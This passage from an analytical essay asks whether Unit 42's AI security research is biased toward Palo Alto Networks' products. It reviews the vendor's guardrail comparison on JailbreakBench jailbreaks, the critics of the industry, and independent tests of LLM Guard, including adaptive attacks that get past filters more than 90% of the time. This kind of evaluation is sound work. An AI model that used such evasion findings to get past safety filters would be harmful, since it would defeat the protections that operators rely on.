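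Five posts are too few to represent all of Unit 42's AI research. Unit 42's website has a Prisma AIRS page of the kind its product boxes link to, so other posts probably do carry the Prisma AIRS label. The boxes are also weak evidence of what the researchers had in mind, because the company can add or change them after publication. Bad Likert Judge has a product box that may be newer than the study.

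The services link the research to the company commercially, but not necessarily to Prisma AIRS. A client who reads about a jailbreak might hire Unit 42 to assess its AI systems, but the posts don't show that Palo Alto Networks bundles these assessments with the platform or that Unit 42's consultants use the platform's red teaming module.

Palo Alto Networks' general statements are the weakest evidence that Unit 42's research reaches Prisma AIRS. The announcements of the deal and the platform in April, July and October 2025 mention Unit 42 only in the standard company description at the end. In the October version, Palo Alto Networks wrote that Unit 42's expertise and threat intelligence enhance the company's products across network security, cloud security, security operations and AI. That covers nearly everything the company sells, so readers can learn very little from it about the red teaming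 module.

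## Can a vendor's research be trusted when it supports the vendor's products?

Unit 42's research can help sell Prisma AIRS even if none of its attacks reached the product. A company that has just read about jailbroken chatbots is more likely to want a guardrail, which Palo Alto Networks sells.

Even if every measurement is correct, a vendor's commercial interest could still shape which questions its researchers ask, what they compare, what they publish and which remedy they recommend. A lock manufacturer, for example, could honestly report how quickly a burglar can pick its rivals' locks. The report would still mislead customers if the company never tested its own locks, or left out that most local burglars climb in through windows.

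### Who has made the objection?

The best evidence for this kind of bias comes from *A tale of two cybers*, in which Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 629 reports about hacking that security companies published from 2009 to 2018. Only 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, which includes activists and journalists, and 22 made such attacks their main subject. The researchers argue that the reports are mainly marketing, so companies write about victims who resemble paying customers.

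Those numbers alone could mean that hackers rarely target activists, so the researchers looked at APT28, a Russian hacking group. One security company had found that 36% of the targets in a 2016 phishing campaign by the group belonged to civil society. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned such targets, and only two gave them priority. This is good evidence that vendors select what they write about, but it concerns the whole industry, and the data end years before Unit 42's AI studies.

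Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he was "deeply suspicious" of guardrails whose sellers advertise that they catch 95% of attacks. He considers 95% a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. He didn't name any companies.

Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* describes how the sales process might work. A vendor attacks a customer's chatbot with automated red teaming, which always finds something because every current model can be broken. The vendor then sells the worried customer a guardrail that doesn't work well. Prisma AIRS includes both automated red teaming and guardrails. Schulhoff was writing about the industry in general and called the example somewhat speculative. Schulhoff also sells courses and private engagements in AI red teaming.

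Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at MIT and the other two at Safe Security, a security vendor. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper factually incorrect and closer to marketing than science, and MIT Sloan removed it. Outsiders could catch the bad number in that paper, but a biased choice of subject is harder to spot.

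Only one of the published complaints is about Unit 42 itself, and it doesn't concern AI. In February, Claims Journal (2026) carried a Reuters report about a spying campaign in which hackers broke into organisations in 37 countries. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that a Unit 42 draft had linked the hackers to Beijing, and that executives ordered a vaguer description because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. China had recently banned the company's software. The published version described a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia".

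Palo Alto Networks first replied that "attribution is irrelevant". A spokesperson, Nicole Hockin, later said the wording reflected how best to inform and protect governments and had no connection to China's procurement rules. She called any suggestion otherwise "speculative and false".

The allegation comes from two anonymous people, and Reuters didn't have the draft's exact wording. If they are right, executives can change a Unit 42 conclusion for business reasons, which would matter for its AI research too. However, the published report still included much of the evidence that pointed to China, such as the hackers' working hours and their interest in the Czech government after its president met the Dalai Lama.

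None of these critics specifically accuses Unit 42's AI research of bias. Checking whether the criticism applies to it requires looking at a study where the company had something to gain.

### The guardrail comparison

Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* is the obvious case to examine, because the company competes with the products the paper tests. In early 2025, Unit 42 sent the same 1,123 prompts to three unnamed cloud platforms, all running the same language model with every safety filter at its strictest setting.

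Of these prompts, 1,000 were harmless, such as maths problems, general knowledge questions and requests to review code. The other 123 were jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Unit 42 picked ones that human judges had rated as successful in earlier tests. The table shows the results for the filters on incoming prompts.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
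|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 51 | 1 |
| 2 | 112 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 114 | 9 | 131 |

Platform 1 reportedly blocked 65 of the 123 jailbreaks (53%), while the other two platforms each blocked more than 90%. The figures for Platform 1 contain a mistake, since the 65 jailbreaks it blocked and the 51 it missed add up to only 116. Depending on how many of the other seven it blocked, its rate was between 53% and 59%, still the lowest of the three.

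Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but it also blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Most of the harmless prompts it blocked were maths questions. Platform 2 would be the better choice for nearly any company, but readers can't choose it because they don't know which product it is.

The researchers said they hid the names to stay impartial. That is a reasonable precaution for a competitor, but it makes the study less useful and prevents anyone from repeating it exactly. The post still points readers to Palo Alto Networks' products in the summary and at the end.

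Unit 42 didn't test Palo Alto Networks' own AI security products. Prisma AIRS didn't exist under that name when the tests ended in March 2025, but the company already had products it could have included. The results support the claim that built-in guardrails vary in quality, but they provide no evidence that the company's own guardrails would do better.

One of Unit 42's main findings is awkward for Palo Alto Networks, which sells filters. When the researchers switched off the input filters, the model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, or 89%. The three platforms' output filters caught 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14. Customers get these refusals from the model without buying a separate guardrail, and Unit 42 called the refusals a robust first line of defence.

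The choice of attacks also favoured the competitors. Schulhoff complains that most guardrail tests use a fixed list of prompts written to attack other models, while a real attacker adapts to the filter. Unit 42 used such a list. Adaptive attacks would probably have made all three platforms perform worse, so a vendor that wanted to make its rivals look bad would have used them.

The study's measurements therefore show little sign of bias. The objection applies more strongly to its choice of products to compare and the remedy it proposes at the end.

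Two consultancies have tested cloud guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with conflicting results. In Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, each provider's product blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks from an automated red teaming tool. Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, tested the same three providers for ML6 with about 80,000 prompts in Dutch. Amazon's guardrail caught 33% of the harmful prompts, Microsoft's 64% and Google's 85%.

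The wide gaps in Unit 42's study are therefore plausible, but they might be quite different with other prompts, languages or settings. Researchers outside the industry can also have conflicts of interest. Cisco's guardrail had the best overall score in the Dutch test, and Sendín lists Cisco among past collaborators.

### The 78% and 6% claim

Palo Alto Networks was less careful in its marketing. In the press release for Prisma AIRS 2.0, it wrote that 78% of organisations "are transforming with AI" but that only 6% have the guardrails to do it securely. This reads like a single finding that 72% of all organisations are using AI without protection.

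The release links two sources, Stanford University's 2025 AI Index and an article on AI security readiness from the news site Help Net Security. The 78% presumably comes from the first and the 6% from the second. If so, nobody measured the gap between the two figures, because that would require asking the same organisations both questions.

The percentages also depend on how each survey defines its terms. A firm might count as an AI user in one survey because its marketing team drafts emails with a chatbot, although few people would say the firm was transforming itself. Another survey might measure whether firms have a formal security strategy, but a firm without one could still have filters on its chatbot. Each percentage could be accurate for the question asked, yet the contrast between them could exaggerate the need for the product in the press release.

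This was a sales claim, and Unit 42 didn't present it as research, so it shouldn't count against the group's experiments. But a reader who sees both under Palo Alto Networks' name may not notice the difference.

### The case for vendor research

Vendors can study things that most academics can't. Unit 42's incident responders work inside companies that attackers have just broken into, so the group could describe how criminals used AI agents in real intrusions during 2026. A university laboratory would have had to guess or build a simulation. Even Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that commercial reports are often the only source of data on hacking, and that they help potential victims defend themselves. They also point out that independent researchers have their own selection bias, toward attacks on civil society.

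Outsiders can't examine a client's private records, so they have to take much more on trust when Unit 42 describes a break-in than when it describes a laboratory test.

Unit 42 often publishes enough detail about its laboratory work for readers to find its mistakes, such as the seven missing prompts on Platform 1 and the inflated increase in Bad Likert Judge. A group that wanted to hide weak results could have published only the headline percentages. The DeepSeek study is an exception because it gave no success rates.

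Unit 42 has also disclosed flaws to the affected companies, as Hadad did with Amazon. The fixes that followed helped Amazon's customers whether or not they bought anything from Palo Alto Networks. The guardrail post doesn't mention whether the researchers told the three platforms about their results.

Several of the group's recommendations don't require a Palo Alto Networks product. Customers can deal with the memory attack and the broad starter permissions through Amazon's own settings. Other researchers at the company published an attack on evaluator models, which the company's own red teaming module relies on. These examples suggest that sales alone don't decide what the company publishes.

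Others can also repeat many of the findings. Anyone can try the published jailbreaks on a current model, although nobody can reproduce the exact success rates without knowing which models Unit 42 tested. Cisco's later tests support the general result, but Cisco is a competitor, so its tests are weaker evidence against commercial bias than a university's would be.

Published methods and repeated experiments protect well against false results but less well against selection, because nobody can check a test that a company decided not to run or a result it decided not to publish. The best way to check the products themselves is to have someone other than the vendor test them.

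### Independent tests of LLM Guard and Prisma AIRS

Outsiders have tested Protect AI's LLM Guard, which anyone could download without asking the vendor. Their results don't show how well Prisma AIRS works, because it is a commercial platform whose filters may be quite different.

The most detailed test, *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), comes from the University of Edinburgh. Palit and Woods wrote or generated 500 prompts, about three quarters of them malicious, for four imaginary applications such as a banking chatbot. They tested the prompts alone and then with the application's standing instructions in front. They also used a public collection of prompts from Deepset, an AI company.

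| Prompts | Attacks LLM Guard caught | Harmless prompts it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh prompts alone | 60% | 12% |
| Edinburgh prompts with the application's instructions | 56% | 36% |
| Deepset collection | 41% | 1% |

Palit and Woods ranked LLM Guard and Lakera Guard, a commercial product, as the two best tools overall. LLM Guard's high rank reflects the weakness of the other tools more than its own quality, since a bank would soon switch off a filter that turned away 36% of honest customers.

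Detection rates also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Without the application's instructions, LLM Guard caught about 98% of the prompts from one attack tool, Garak, but only 12% of those from another, PromptMap. It was fairly slow as well, adding about 1.6 seconds to each prompt, while Lakera Guard added less than a tenth of a second.

LLM Guard did much worse in Wavestone's test, where it labelled every prompt harmless and so missed every attack. The testers used the default settings, with no custom rules. LLM Guard is a collection of separate filters, so the result may have depended on which ones were active. Still, a company that installed it the same way would have had no protection from these attacks.

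Protect AI also made a separate model for detecting prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks that adapted to the model's responses got past it more than 90% of the time.

None of these groups tested Prisma AIRS. The Edinburgh researchers searched for tools in August 2024, before Prisma AIRS existed, but their experience suggests why tests of commercial products are scarce. They found 13 tools, nine of them proprietary, and could evaluate only seven because most proprietary vendors didn't take part. A vendor can keep its product out of a comparison by refusing access, without having to suppress a bad result.

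Care (2025), in *Generative AI Defense*, reviewed Prisma AIRS and eight competing products for the industry analyst firm KuppingerCole. The firm's method covers innovation and market presence as well as technical capabilities, so a customer couldn't tell from a good rating how many attacks a product stops. Microsoft, one of the eight competitors, distributes a copy of the review.

Care found that most products could detect basic jailbreaks and prompt injections but largely didn't address more sophisticated attacks, including instructions hidden in outside content and attacks that unfold over several steps. Unit 42 has studied both of these types of attack. Care also warned that success in traditional security doesn't guarantee an effective AI security product, and that the platforms from Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and IBM can make customers dependent on one supplier.

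A prospective customer could learn more by repeating Unit 42's guardrail test with Prisma AIRS included. The test would require a trial account, a few hundred new attacks and a larger set of ordinary prompts from the customer's own users.
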